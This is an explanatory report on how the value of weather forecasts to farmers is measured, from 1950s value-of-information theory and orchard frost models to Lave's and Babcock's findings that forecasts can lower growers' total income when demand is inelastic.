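# Do better weather forecasts raise crop yields and farm income?

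## What counts as a better forecast and as a gain for a farm

Farmers use weather forecasts to choose crops, pick planting dates and time jobs such as spraying and harvesting. Since the 1950s, economists and meteorologists have tried to work out how much forecasts are worth to farmers. They began with calculations for orchards and raisin growers, and more recently they have run trials in Africa and South Asia in which they send forecasts to some farmers and not to others.

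*Better weather forecasting*, by the research group Rethink Priorities (2023), cites an estimate that worldwide public and private spending on weather and climate information passed $56 billion in 2014–15. Governments justify part of their share by the benefits to farmers. In 2025, 38 million Indian farmers received monsoon forecasts made with artificial intelligence. Whether such spending and forecasts raise crop yields and farm income depends on what makes a forecast better and which kind of gain one counts.

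### One season on a rain-fed farm

A hypothetical farmer has one hectare, no irrigation and a rainy season that usually starts in June. In April she decides how much land to sow, whether to grow maize or the hardier sorghum, and whether to borrow money for fertilizer. The relevant forecast is a seasonal one, which meteorologists issue weeks or months ahead. At best it changes the estimated chance of a wetter season than usual, say from 50% to 60%, but it cannot predict the weather on any particular day.

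By June the farmer has to decide when to plant. If she sows after the first shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings die and she has to buy seed again. If she waits too long, she loses growing time. She needs to know the date of monsoon onset, the start of continuous rain after which planting is safe, and she needs it early enough to have seed and labour ready.

Once the crop is up, short-range forecasts, which cover the next few days, become the useful ones. Heavy rain washes away fertilizer and pesticide, so a farmer wants dry weather when she applies them. She also wants several dry days in a row for the harvest.

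A forecast's lead time, meaning how far ahead of the weather it comes, has to match the time a farmer needs to act. A day's warning is enough to postpone spraying but not to choose a different crop. Weather centres also divide their forecasts by lead time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose global model many countries rely on, issues detailed forecasts for about two weeks ahead, a general outlook to 46 days and a seasonal forecast beyond that.

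It is not settled which of these matters most to poor farmers. Rethink Priorities judged that forecasts for 10 to 30 days and for whole seasons matter more than forecasts for one to three days. It cited a study from Burkina Faso in which farmers were willing to pay about $15 for seasonal information and about $4 for a ten-day forecast. Yet it ended the same review by advising researchers to look at shorter lead times. There is a trade-off because farmers make the decisions with the most money at stake early in the year, when forecasters know least.

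### How forecasters measure skill

If rain falls on three days out of ten in the farmer's district at this time of year, someone who predicts "dry" every day will be right seven times in ten without any information about the coming weather. Counting correct forecasts is therefore a poor guide to quality, so meteorologists compare a forecast with climatology, the historical pattern of weather for that place and date. The improvement over climatology is the forecast's skill. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2020), in *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall in the Tropics*, use a scale on which a perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than climatology scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

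The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of rain and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. Lower scores are better. For example, over ten days with three wet ones, climatology gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Its squared error is 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry day, so its Brier score is 0.21.

Now let a forecaster give a 60% chance on three of the days and 20% on the other seven, and let rain fall on two of the three and one of the seven. The average squared error is 0.156, and

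skill = 1 − 0.156 / 0.21 ≈ 0.26.

If the forecaster had separated the days in the same way but simply said "rain" on the three and "dry" on the seven, she would have been right on eight days of ten. Her error would be 0.20 and her skill only 0.05. The person who always predicts "dry" has a skill of −0.43. Most of the forecaster's skill in this example comes from stating her uncertainty honestly, which is hard to do in a text message to a farmer because there is often room for little more than "rain" or "dry".

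### How much forecasts have improved, and where

Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet's *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measured this on the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, outside the tropics, which steers storms but which farmers don't act on directly. Forecasts closer to the ground have improved similarly. In the UK, the Met Office can predict the weather four days ahead about as well as it could predict the next day's weather three decades earlier, according to Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (2024). *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of ECMWF's temperature forecasts with errors of roughly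 five degrees or more fell from about 7% to 3% in twenty years.

Rainfall forecasts are harder to improve than temperature forecasts. ECMWF's model upgrade of November 2024 brought its largest single gain since 2011 in forecasting the upper atmosphere, and cut the number of large temperature errors north of the tropics by about 10%. It improved rainfall skill by only 0.5–1%, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. The centre's AI model has improved rainfall forecasts more, by the equivalent of half a day to a day of lead time.

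Progress in seasonal forecasting cannot be summed up in a figure like a day per decade. Most places have only one or two rainy seasons a year to check forecasts against, and a good score may owe more to a strong El Niño than to a better model. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Bauer and colleagues wrote that forecasters can predict these sea temperatures three to four months ahead, and most seasonal skill depends on those predictions. In 2025, when neither El Niño nor La Niña was strong, Haiden and Chevallier rated ECMWF's seasonal skill as modest. Forecasts a few weeks ahead have not improved steadily either. ECMWF's three-week temperature forecasts improved substantially from 2005 to 2012, then barely at all for years.

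Seasonal forecasts have a different regional pattern of skill. Haiden and colleagues find that ECMWF's seasonal model, when rerun on past years, generally has high skill in the tropics and little in Europe. Much of the tropical skill may not be in forecasting rain, which could limit its value to farmers. Rethink Priorities cites 2014 work by Weisheimer and Palmer that found seasonal temperature forecasts useful in poor regions but rainfall forecasts only "marginally useful" for much of the year.

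Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023) found in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* that, on average, people in high-income countries get a more accurate temperature forecast for a week ahead than people in low-income countries get for the next day. Accuracy has risen everywhere since 1985, but the gap has persisted.

Vogel and colleagues tested forecasts of tropical rainfall, which is what the farmer in the example cares about. They compared one- to five-day forecasts from ECMWF and Canada's weather service with satellite estimates of rain. In predicting whether it would rain, both beat climatology on only about half of tropical land. A statistical correction for systematic errors raised that share above 80%, though over tropical Africa even corrected forecasts were hardly better than climatology. Forecasts of total rain over five days often had more skill than forecasts for a single day,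 because a storm arriving a day late affects them less. These five-day forecasts may help a farmer choose a planting week.

Newer methods of correcting forecasts do better. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's uncorrected daily rain forecasts, averaged over the region, were less accurate than climatology after two to three days. The team trained a neural network to adjust those forecasts toward satellite measurements, and the adjusted forecasts beat climatology for all seven days tested. Two purely AI weather models did about as well after statistical correction, so the correction seems to matter more here than the choice of model. The network runs on a laptop, and meteorologists in the region use it every day. It added little in the driest areas, such as northern Somalia.

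Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute the forecast gap between rich and poor countries partly to weather that is harder to predict in some regions and partly to missing measurements. More weather stations report from Germany than from all of Africa, according to World Bank and World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures cited in the science magazine Eos. Experts disagree about how much new stations would help. WMO's *Closing the gap in observations* cites an ECMWF experiment in which filling the gaps in observations could cut forecast errors in Africa by 30%. But Vogel and colleagues point to field campaigns that launched many extra weather balloons over West Africa and improved forecasts there only a little, which suggests that the models are a large part of the problem. Rethink Priorities estimated that the return on paying for more stations would fall well short of the threshold that its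 client, the funder Open Philanthropy, set for grants.

### From forecast to income

A forecast can raise a farmer's income only if it is accurate and reaches her before she decides. She must also believe it and act differently because of it, and the new decision must earn her more than the one she would otherwise have made.

Accuracy here means that a forecast improves on what the farmer expected before hearing it, which is slightly different from skill. A forecast with positive skill may tell her nothing new if she reads the local signs well. If she badly misjudges when the rains usually come, even plain climatology would help.

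A forecast may raise average farm income only slightly because many farmers don't receive it or don't act on it. A 2019 review by Vaughan and colleagues, summarized by Rethink Priorities, found that between 5% and 82% of farmers across West and East Africa had access to forecasts, depending on the study. About 74% of African farmers with access used them. Suppose a forecast reaches 50 farmers in a village of 100 farmers, 37 of them take it into account, and 18 of those change their planting date and gain $50 each. The average gain across the village is $9. Farm incomes commonly differ by hundreds of dollars between households and from year to year, so a researcher would struggle to detect that gain. The change in planting dates would be much easier to detect.

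Some farmers cannot change much in response to a forecast. Experts told Rethink Priorities that many smallholders grow low-yielding cereal varieties because the crops are less sensitive to weather. This protects them in a bad year but leaves less for a forecast to improve.

A good decision based on a forecast can still lose money in a given season. If a farmer buys extra fertilizer because a wet season is 70% likely, she will regret it in three such years out of ten. The value of a forecast is an average over many seasons, but most trials last only one or two. Vaughan and colleagues found yield gains from forecasts ranging from about 9% to 66%, but in some cases farmers with forecasts did worse than the comparison group.

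### Yield, profit and welfare

Yield is the harvest per unit of land. Revenue is the harvest times its price, and farm profit is revenue minus the cost of producing the crop. The three can move in different directions, as some made-up but plausible numbers for the one-hectare farm show.

| | Fertilizer, labour and other costs | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Revenue at $200 a tonne | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
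| Wet season, no forecast | $150 | 2.0 | $400 | $250 |
| Wet season, forecast | $235 | 2.4 | $480 | $245 |
| Dry season, no forecast | $150 | 1.1 | $220 | $70 |
| Dry season, forecast | $60 | 0.9 | $180 | $120 |

In the wet season the forecast leads her to spend $50 more on fertilizer and $35 on hired weeding. Her yield rises by 20%, but her profit falls by $5. In the dry season she cuts her spending, harvests less than she would have without the forecast, and ends up $50 better off. A researcher who recorded only yields would call the wet-season forecast a success and the dry-season one a failure.

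Profit can also mislead. If her family does the extra weeding in the wet season, the $35 disappears from the accounts and profit appears to rise to $280, even though the family put in the extra hours. Prices can fall when many growers act on the same forecast and all bring more to market. A drought forecast might persuade her to sow half the field and take a job in town, which would reduce the harvest and the farm's profit but raise the household's income. Household welfare also includes how much the family eats, how much it owes and how exposed it is to a bad year, so it can improve even if average profit doesn't change.

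### Access and accuracy

A government can help farmers by sending them a forecast they did not have before, or by making the forecast they already get more accurate. Most trials test only access to a forecast, because researchers can easily choose at random which villages receive a text message. Testing accuracy is much harder, because researchers must either knowingly give some farmers a worse forecast or find places where the same service happens to be more or less accurate.

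The two effects can differ greatly in size. In the rainfall example above, gaining a forecast with a skill of 0.26 where there was none before might well change when the farmer sprays. Raising the skill from 0.26 to 0.30 might change nothing if she would have sprayed on the same day either way, but it could matter a great deal if farmers ignore a forecast until it is right often enough to trust. Access to a forecast with no skill could leave farmers worse off than relying on their own judgement.

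The gain from receiving a forecast is easily confused with the gain from a better one. Rethink Priorities set out to study better forecasts for farmers who already receive them, but its evidence included a 2018 survey in Ghana evaluating Ignitia, a company that sends rain forecasts by text message. Farmers who started using the service reported earning $476 more a year on average, with a median of $168. This is a gain from access to forecasts, and the estimate is shaky because people who sign up may differ from those who do not. The gap between the mean and the median also implies that a minority of farmers had most of the gain.

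One of the clearest estimates of the value of accuracy itself comes from outside farming. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine calculated that Americans would pay $112 billion for day-ahead forecasts that were 50% more accurate for the rest of the century, counting only the benefit of avoided deaths.

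## 1950s to 1980s: valuing a forecast by the decisions it changes

In the early 1950s statisticians developed a general theory of when one source of information is more useful than another for making a decision. Over the next three decades economists and meteorologists applied this approach to farms, notably to fruit growers deciding on spring nights whether to protect their trees from frost. Most of their results are ex ante estimates, meaning they come from a model of how growers would use a forecast, not from records of what growers earned after receiving one.

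### The value of information

The value of information is the profit a farmer can expect if she decides after hearing the forecast, less the profit she can expect if she decides without it. As a formula:

value = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[π(a, w) | s] − maxₐ E[π(a, w)]

Here s is a forecast she might receive, and P(s) is how often she receives it. An action, such as lighting heaters in an orchard, is a, the weather is w, and π is the profit from that action in that weather. E is the average over possible weather, and "| s" means the average uses the probabilities given forecast s. In the first term she can choose a different action for each forecast, while in the second she must choose a single action based on her prior belief, which is what she expected before hearing any forecast.

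The value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the forecast and do what she would have done without it, which earns her the second term on average. The value is zero if the same action is best whatever the forecast.

This shows whether a forecast is better than nothing, but not whether one forecast is better than another. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) called one source of information more informative than another if a person can do at least as well with it as with the other in every decision problem. He compared this definition with a test that involves no decisions: whether someone holding the first signal could produce the second by adding random noise to it. He proved that passing the test makes a signal more informative, and that the reverse also holds when there are only two possible states, such as frost and no frost. Blackwell (1953),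 in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that the two conditions are equivalent.

Blackwell's theorem therefore guarantees that if one forecast is a noisier version of another, no farmer can expect to lose by switching to the better one, whatever her costs, options or prior beliefs. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a person can always discard information but cannot restore what is missing. The farmer may still do worse on a particular night, because the guarantee covers only her average expected result. It also applies only to a single decision maker whose choices don't affect anyone else's.

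### A frosty night in an orchard

Meteorologists usually calculate a forecast's value with the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. A grower can pay a cost C to protect her crop. If she doesn't pay and frost comes, she suffers a loss L. When the probability of frost is p, her average loss without protection is p × L, so she should protect the crop whenever p is greater than C/L.

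In a hypothetical orchard, frost comes on 5% of spring nights. Running heaters costs $100 per hectare per night, and a frost without heaters destroys $1,000 of fruit per hectare, so the grower should run them when the probability of frost is above 10%. With no forecast, she puts the chance of frost at 5% every night, so she never runs the heaters and loses an average of $50 per hectare per night. With a perfect forecast, she would run them only on the nights with frost and spend an average of $5 per hectare per night.

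Suppose instead that she has a forecast that predicts 80% of frosts and gives false alarms on 5% of the other nights. In 100 nights, it correctly predicts four frosts, misses one and gives 4.75 false alarms on average. She pays for heaters on 8.75 nights and loses one night's fruit, for a total of $1,875, or $18.75 a night. A forecast that predicts 90% of frosts and gives false alarms on 3% of the other nights lowers the average to $12.35 a night.

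The next table repeats the calculation for two other growers, who face the same frosts but have different heating costs. Each follows a forecast only if doing so is cheaper than ignoring it.

| Average cost per hectare and night | No forecast | 80% caught, 5% false alarms | 90% caught, 3% false alarms | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection costs $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.74 | $0.50 |
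| Protection costs $100 | $50.00 | $18.75 | $12.35 | $5.00 |
| Protection costs $500 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $41.75 | $25.00 |

The first forecast is worth nothing to the grower whose protection costs $500. She should protect her crop only when frost is more than 50% likely, and frost follows only 46% of that forecast's alarms. Frost follows 61% of the second forecast's alarms, so she starts using it and saves $8.25 a night on average.

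The first forecast also doesn't change what a grower does if protection costs her $10. Without a forecast she protects every night, because protection is worthwhile for her whenever the chance of frost is above 1%. She still protects every night with the forecast, because frost comes on 1.1% of the nights when it predicts none.

These growers gain very different amounts from receiving a forecast and from having a more accurate one. The grower who pays $100 gains $31.25 a night from the first forecast and another $6.40 from the improvement. The grower who pays $500 gains nothing from the first forecast and $8.25 from the improvement, which is more than the improvement adds for the grower already using the forecast.

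None of the three could prefer the first forecast, because it is a noisier version of the second in Blackwell's sense. Anyone with the second forecast could reproduce the first by randomly cancelling about 11% of its alarms and adding alarms on about 2% of the nights without one.

Real growers seem to be closer to the low-C/L end of the table. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.03 for drying raisins. He also shows that a forecast provides the largest share of a perfect forecast's value to users whose C/L equals the frequency of the bad weather. For these users, always protecting and never protecting cost the same on average, so neither is the better choice without a forecast.

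### Frost forecasts in Oregon and Washington

Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976), in *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, applied the value-of-information formula to pear growers in Oregon. Baquet had already written a thesis on the subject, *An economic evaluation of frost forecasting in Jackson County* (1974). The 1976 paper simulated a grower's decisions about frost protection while varying the accuracy of the forecast and the grower's prior knowledge and attitude to risk. Averaged over the season, the US Weather Service's forecasts were worth $5.39 per acre per day, about 63% of the $8.57 that perfect forecasts would have been worth.

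The study also estimated a value of $4.73 for growers who cared only about average profit, which suggests that dislike of risk added a little to the value of the forecasts. For "completely ignorant" growers the value was $191.39, about 35 times the main estimate. The second term in the formula is very low for a grower with no idea how likely frost is, so almost any forecast looks very valuable. No orchardist is that ignorant, but the gap shows that ex ante estimates can be far too high when they assume farmers know less than they do.

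Katz, Murphy and Winkler published a more elaborate model in 1982, for apple, pear and peach growers in the Yakima Valley of Washington State. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), summarizes it. The cost-loss model treats each night separately, but buds that die in April leave less fruit to protect in May. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best sequence of choices when each one affects what is at stake later. For the stages from bud break to small fruit, they estimated how much of the crop a given minimum temperature would destroy.

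They then varied the accuracy of the forecast. The typical error in predicting the night's minimum temperature was 3.6 °C using climatology alone, about 2.1 °C for 1970s Weather Service forecasts, and zero for a perfect forecast. The values below are gains over climatology, as a share of the crop's total value.

| | Value of crop per hectare | Gain from 1970s forecasts | Gain from perfect forecasts |
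|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | $5,802 | 34% | 52% |
| Pears | $4,586 | 27% | 42% |
| Peaches | $3,064 | 22% | 45% |

The forecasts of the time were worth nearly $2,000 per hectare for apples. The first improvements in accuracy were worth the most. Going from climatology to the 1970s forecasts removed 42% of the error but delivered about 65% of the possible gain for apples. Each degree of error removed up to that point was worth about 23% of the apple crop, and each remaining degree would have been worth about 9%. For peaches, the value per degree fell less, from about 15% of the crop to 11%.

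The model assumed that growers decided once, early in the night, using only the forecast. Stewart, Katz and Murphy (1984), in *Value of Weather Information*, found that growers in the same valley also used temperature and dew point readings taken after the forecast came out, and decided repeatedly during the night whether to protect. Because growers would still have these readings without the forecast, comparing the forecast with climatology alone probably overstates its value. The same team began revising the model to reflect how growers decided.

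Growers' later behaviour still suggests that the forecasts were worth something. After the Weather Service stopped its fruit-frost forecasts in the late 1980s, large growers and those with serious frost problems hired private forecasters, often sharing the cost in groups, according to FAO. Today Washington State University's weather network issues daily frost-risk assessments for the Yakima and neighbouring valleys, and the state's tree fruit association pays part of the cost, according to WSU Tree Fruit's *Weather with AgWeatherNet Daily Frost Forecasts and Risk Mitigation Decision Support Tools*. This shows that some growers think the forecasts are worth paying for, but it doesn't confirm a figure like 34% of the crop.

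### Why a more skilful forecast can be worth less

Allan Murphy, who worked on both Yakima studies, later separated the quality of a forecast from its value in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). Murphy defined quality as how well forecasts match the weather that follows, which skill scores measure, and value as the benefit to the people who use the forecasts. Murphy noted that value doesn't rise in proportion to quality, and may even fall as quality rises if one judges quality by a single score.

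In the orchard example, a forecast with a lower skill score can be worth more to some growers. Suppose a third forecast catches 95% of frosts but gives false alarms on 10% of other nights. Suppose also that each forecast comes with accurate probabilities, so growers know that an alarm from the third one means a 33% chance of frost. The third forecast's Brier skill is then about 0.28, against 0.33 for the first. Yet a grower who pays $100 for protection would prefer the third, which brings her average cost to $16.75 instead of $18.75, because a missed frost costs her ten times as much as a night of wasted heating. If protection cost $400, the first forecast would save a grower $5 a night and the third would save her nothing. Neither forecast is a noisier version of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them, and the Brier score ranks them in the wrong order for some growers.

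*On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) examined the same problem in a more realistic orchard, with three possible actions and three kinds of night. With more than two possible outcomes, a more accurate probability forecast is not necessarily more valuable.

Richardson showed that the Brier skill score equals the overall value of a forecast to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Few real groups look like that, and the score can mislead badly if most farmers have low ratios. In his example, ECMWF forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead, had a Brier skill of only 0.06. Such rain fell on about 2% of occasions. But the users best placed to benefit, who had low cost-loss ratios, could get about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

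The form of the forecast also matters. ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with rain gives a probability of rain. Each user can then choose the probability at which to act, whereas a single yes-or-no forecast sets the same threshold for everyone. For ordinary rain five days ahead, Richardson found that ECMWF's single forecast was useless to anyone with a cost-loss ratio below about 0.2 or above about 0.6, while the probabilities helped a much wider range of users. His earlier paper, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000), compared 10 model runs with 50. The extra runs made little difference to the standard skill scores but brought substantial benefits to a range of users. He later found that, at least for rare events, extra runs helped most at low cost-loss ratios like those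 of orchardists and raisin growers.

AI weather models have made the question practical again, because forecasters now choose between very different models with similar scores. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared ECMWF's ensemble with an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen, using forecasts for Europe in 2021. They simulated users deciding whether to protect plants from frost, and varied the temperature that kills the plants and the relative cost of protecting them. Fifteen days ahead, the two models scored about the same on temperature. But with the AI model, users with hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, paid up to 15% less, while users with sensitive plants paid up to 11% more.

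Orchardists don't decide about heaters 15 days ahead, so these percentages are weak evidence about frost protection in practice. They are still a good reason not to choose a forecast model for farmers by its average score alone. On another task, in which wind farms commit in advance to supplying electricity, the two models performed about equally well. The researchers suspect this is because the wind task depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as a general score does, while frost protection depends on a narrow band of temperatures.

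### What these calculations assume

The model requires values for C and L. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather-dependent decisions with published cost functions, found none, and had to invent plausible ones. Small changes in these numbers can greatly change a forecast's value. If heaters save only 60% of the fruit, the first forecast is worth $15.25 a night to the $100 grower, less than half of the original $31.25. Richardson shows that the rule still works if L is only the part of the loss that protection prevents, but someone has to find out how large that part is. A risk-averse grower will also protect at lower probabilities than C/L, which may reduce her average profit and still leave her better off.

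The calculations also assume that users understand the forecast correctly, and Blackwell's guarantee fails if they don't. If the grower whose protection costs $500 took the first forecast's alarms at face value and protected after each one, she would be $3.75 a night worse off than with no forecast. Weisheimer and Palmer (2013), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, describe the same danger for a farmer choosing a crop. If she plants on the strength of an 80% chance of a wet season, and such forecasts come true only half the time, she may lose the entire benefit. They therefore argue for judging seasonal forecasts mainly by reliability, meaning that things forecast with 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. They would give the highest rating to a system that usually repeated climatology but could be trusted whenever its forecasts differed from climatology, even though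 its Brier skill might be small.

By this standard, the ECMWF seasonal forecasts of the time were very uneven. Forecasts of wet June-to-August seasons in East Africa were reliable enough to be very useful for decisions. In northern Europe, dry summers occurred less often when their forecast probability was higher.

People may underuse even a reliable forecast. The standard model assumes a perfectly informed user, whereas *What is the true value of forecasts?* models one who learns from experience whether following the forecast pays. Such users gain less from a forecast than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is largest when the forecast's skill and the user's cost-loss ratio are both intermediate.

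False alarms can also make people stop heeding warnings. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss model in *The boy who cried wolf*. In their simplest version, the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability threshold at which the forecaster issues it, so a forecaster who warns only when the danger is at least 70% likely persuades 70% of the audience. If all probabilities of danger are equally common and C/L is 0.1, the best threshold rises from 10% to about 59%. The true relationship between false alarms and trust is surely less neat, but a service that sends farmers yes-or-no messages still can't set the threshold from their costs and losses alone.

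Finally, the models hold the price of fruit fixed. This is reasonable for one orchard, whose harvest is too small to affect the price, but much less so when a whole valley of growers receives the same forecast and saves its fruit on the same night.

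## 1963 to 1990: why a forecast that helps one grower can lower income for all

In *The Value of Better Weather Information to the Raisin Industry* (1963), the economist Lester Lave accounted for the effect of crop size on price. He found that a California raisin grower who alone had a better forecast of autumn rain would earn considerably more. But if every grower had it, the bigger crop would push the price down so far that the industry would earn less.

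### Grapes on the ground

Most California raisins dry in the open. In late August and September, pickers cut the grapes and spread them on paper trays on the ground. In *Science of Sun Dried Raisins*, Peacock and Christensen (1996) timed the drying at 13 days in 1994 and 16 days in 1995, with no rain in either year.

The grower has to decide when to pick, since grapes left on the vine gain sugar but a later harvest makes rain on the trays more likely. A quarter of an inch or less probably does little damage if dry weather follows, according to California Viticulture's *Handling Raisins in the Event of Rain* (2011). Repeated rain is far worse. In the Los Angeles Times' *He Plants Grapes, and an Untimely Rain Brings Him a Harvest* (1989), a farmer described having 35,000 trays on the ground when it rained three times in one September. The grapes swelled, sand lodged in their wrinkles and rot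 spread. Growers still run this risk. Colón's *Valley raisin industry 'hit hard' by late summer storm* (2025) reports that most of the grapes were already picked and on the ground when a storm reached Fresno County in September 2025.

A grower who knew that rain was coming could pick early and accept less sugar, or sell the grapes fresh or to a winery. The grower would need the forecast before picking, and it would have to cover the whole drying period, so Lave valued forecasts made three weeks ahead. A perfect one would be worth $90.95 an acre to the only grower who received it. Multiplying that by the industry's roughly 223,000 bearing acres in 1960 gives $20.3 million.

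Detailed forecasts still reach only about two weeks ahead, so nobody can supply such a forecast and $90.95 is an upper limit. Lave himself objected to the multiplication, which he called a possible "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that what holds for one grower holds for all.

### What a bigger crop does to the price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. If it is −0.4, a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 0.4%, so growers with 1% more to sell have to accept a price about 2.5% lower. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1.

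Suppose forecasts raise the output of a crop by 2% without changing its cost. If the elasticity of demand is −0.4, the price falls by about 5% and revenue falls by about 3% (1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969). If it is −2, the price falls by about 1% and revenue rises by about 1%. The next table shows who ends up with the money for every $100 of crop that growers sold before.

| Elasticity | Price | Growers | Buyers | Total |
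|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −5% | −$3.10 | +$5.05 | +$1.95 |
| −2 | −1% | +$0.98 | +$1.01 | +$1.99 |

Buyers gain what they save on the amount they already bought, plus a little on the extra food. The total gain to buyers and growers is almost the same in both rows, because the forecast adds about $2 worth of food either way. How they split it depends on the elasticity of demand, and buyers get about half even when demand is elastic.

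Growers can't escape the loss by ignoring the forecast. Suppose a grower's crop would sell for $100 if nobody had the forecast, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.4. If she alone uses the forecast, she earns $102. If everyone uses it, she earns $96.90. If everyone except her uses it, she sells the same harvest as before at a lower price and earns $95. Each grower therefore earns more by using the forecast, whether or not the others do. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't apply here because each grower's income depends on what her neighbours do.

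Lave estimated a demand curve from raisin industry data and found that demand was inelastic, so a larger crop would bring growers less total revenue. Forecasts would hardly change their costs, so profit would fall along with revenue, at least in the short run.

Lave then looked beyond raisins. Better forecasts could let growers produce the same crop on fewer acres, and he considered a simple tax to move the freed land and workers to other uses. But demand for the other crops that growers might plant was also inelastic in the short run, so extra supplies would depress those prices too. Lave concluded that better forecasts would bring a net loss in the short run, though regulation might offer some relief. His net loss leaves out buyers' savings, which would outweigh the growers' loss, as they do in the table.

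The $20 million estimate is still cited, but without its original warning. *By the Numbers* (Barosh, 2025) includes it in a list of forecast benefits written for Colorado State University's atmospheric research institute, giving it as the value of rain forecasts to raisin growers, equal to about $206 million today.

### Babcock's model

In *The Equilibrium Effects of Improved Climate Forecasting* (1987), the agricultural economist Bruce Babcock modeled how growers would behave once they knew that better forecasts lowered prices, which Lave had not worked out. He published a later version as *The Value of Weather Information in Market Equilibrium* (1990).

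In the model the weather is either good or bad, with equal probability. Farmers apply an input such as fertilizer, which raises yields more in good weather, before they know which it will be. A forecast predicts one or the other and is right with probability p, which runs from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The farmers are identical and care only about average profit. Each is too small to affect the price but correctly foresees how the others will respond to the forecast and how that will change the price. The region that receives the forecast grows the entire crop.

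A forecast of good weather gives farmers a reason to use more fertilizer, because each pound will add more to the harvest, and a reason to use less, because everyone will have a large harvest and the price will be low. In Babcock's main case, where weather scales the whole harvest up or down, the two effects cancel when the price elasticity of demand is −1. If demand is elastic, farmers use more fertilizer before good years and less before bad ones, and more accurate forecasts raise average profit. If demand is inelastic, they do the opposite, and more accurate forecasts lower average profit.

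Lave's growers lose income because they produce more, but Babcock's can lose income even while producing less. Here is an invented example that follows the rules of Babcock's model. The elasticity is −0.5, the harvest rises with the square root of fertilizer use, and a harvest of 100 sells for $1 a unit.

| | Harvest in a good year | Harvest in a bad year | Average harvest | Average revenue | Average profit |
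|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 125 | 75 | 100 | $106.70 | $53.30 |
| Perfect forecast | 114 | 81 | 97 | $105.90 | $53.00 |

The forecast evens out the harvests. Demand is so inelastic that growers as a group earn most in bad years, when the price rises by a larger percentage than the harvest falls. When growers know a bad year is coming, each adds fertilizer to profit from the high price, and together they bring it down. Buyers gain about $1.50 a year on average, four times what growers lose, even though there is slightly less to eat.

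Babcock also tried the idea on cotton, using fertilizer experiments from Mississippi and 40 years of May rainfall. The farmer chooses how much nitrogen to apply at planting, and a forecast tells her whether the next month will be wet or dry. The figures are average profits per acre.

| Elasticity of demand | No forecast | Perfect forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed | $548.45 | $549.35 | +$0.90 |
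| −2 | $532.50 | $532.81 | +$0.31 |
| −1 | $516.57 | $516.24 | −$0.33 |
| −0.7 | $502.98 | $502.07 | −$0.91 |
| −0.3 | $443.52 | $439.66 | −$3.86 |

The possible loss is about four times the possible gain, but both are under 1% of profit. A perfect forecast changes a 165-pound fertilizer dose by only about seven pounds. Lave's figure for a single grower is a hundred times larger because rain on drying raisins can ruin a crop that is already grown. Contrary to the theory, the cotton farmers used more nitrogen before a wet May at every elasticity, because the extra rain mattered more to them than the lower price.

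In the same calculations, a forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth $0.15 an acre at a fixed price, and raising its accuracy to 100% adds another $0.75. In the orchards of the Yakima Valley, by contrast, the first improvements were worth most, because a frost forecast can switch an orchardist from no protection to full protection. A weak rain forecast shifts the cotton farmer's dose by only two or three pounds, and a small change to a dose that was already nearly right has little effect on profit. When demand is inelastic, most of the loss to farmers also comes from accuracy above 70%. At an elasticity of −0.3, a 70% forecast costs them $0.62 and a perfect one costs $3.86.

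Babcock concluded that farmers who face inelastic demand are better off, as a group, without weather forecasting. That follows from the model's assumptions, but several of them are unusual in practice. The model has one crop, no storage and no growers outside the forecast area.

### Who gains, and which growers keep the gain

The "buyers" in these tables include packers, millers and shops as well as households. How much of a lower price reaches households depends on how hard those firms compete. Livestock farmers gain when forecasts make grain cheaper. Growers of other crops gain if pickers become easier to hire, and lose if raisin growers switch to their crops.

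Estimates for a whole farm sector often add together the gains and losses of producers and consumers. *Value of Improved Long-Range Weather Information*, by Adams, Bryant and colleagues, uses a model in which prices respond to harvests, and puts the value of perfect El Niño forecasts for the south-eastern United States at about $145 million a year. That total includes consumers' gains, so it could be positive even if farmers lost money.

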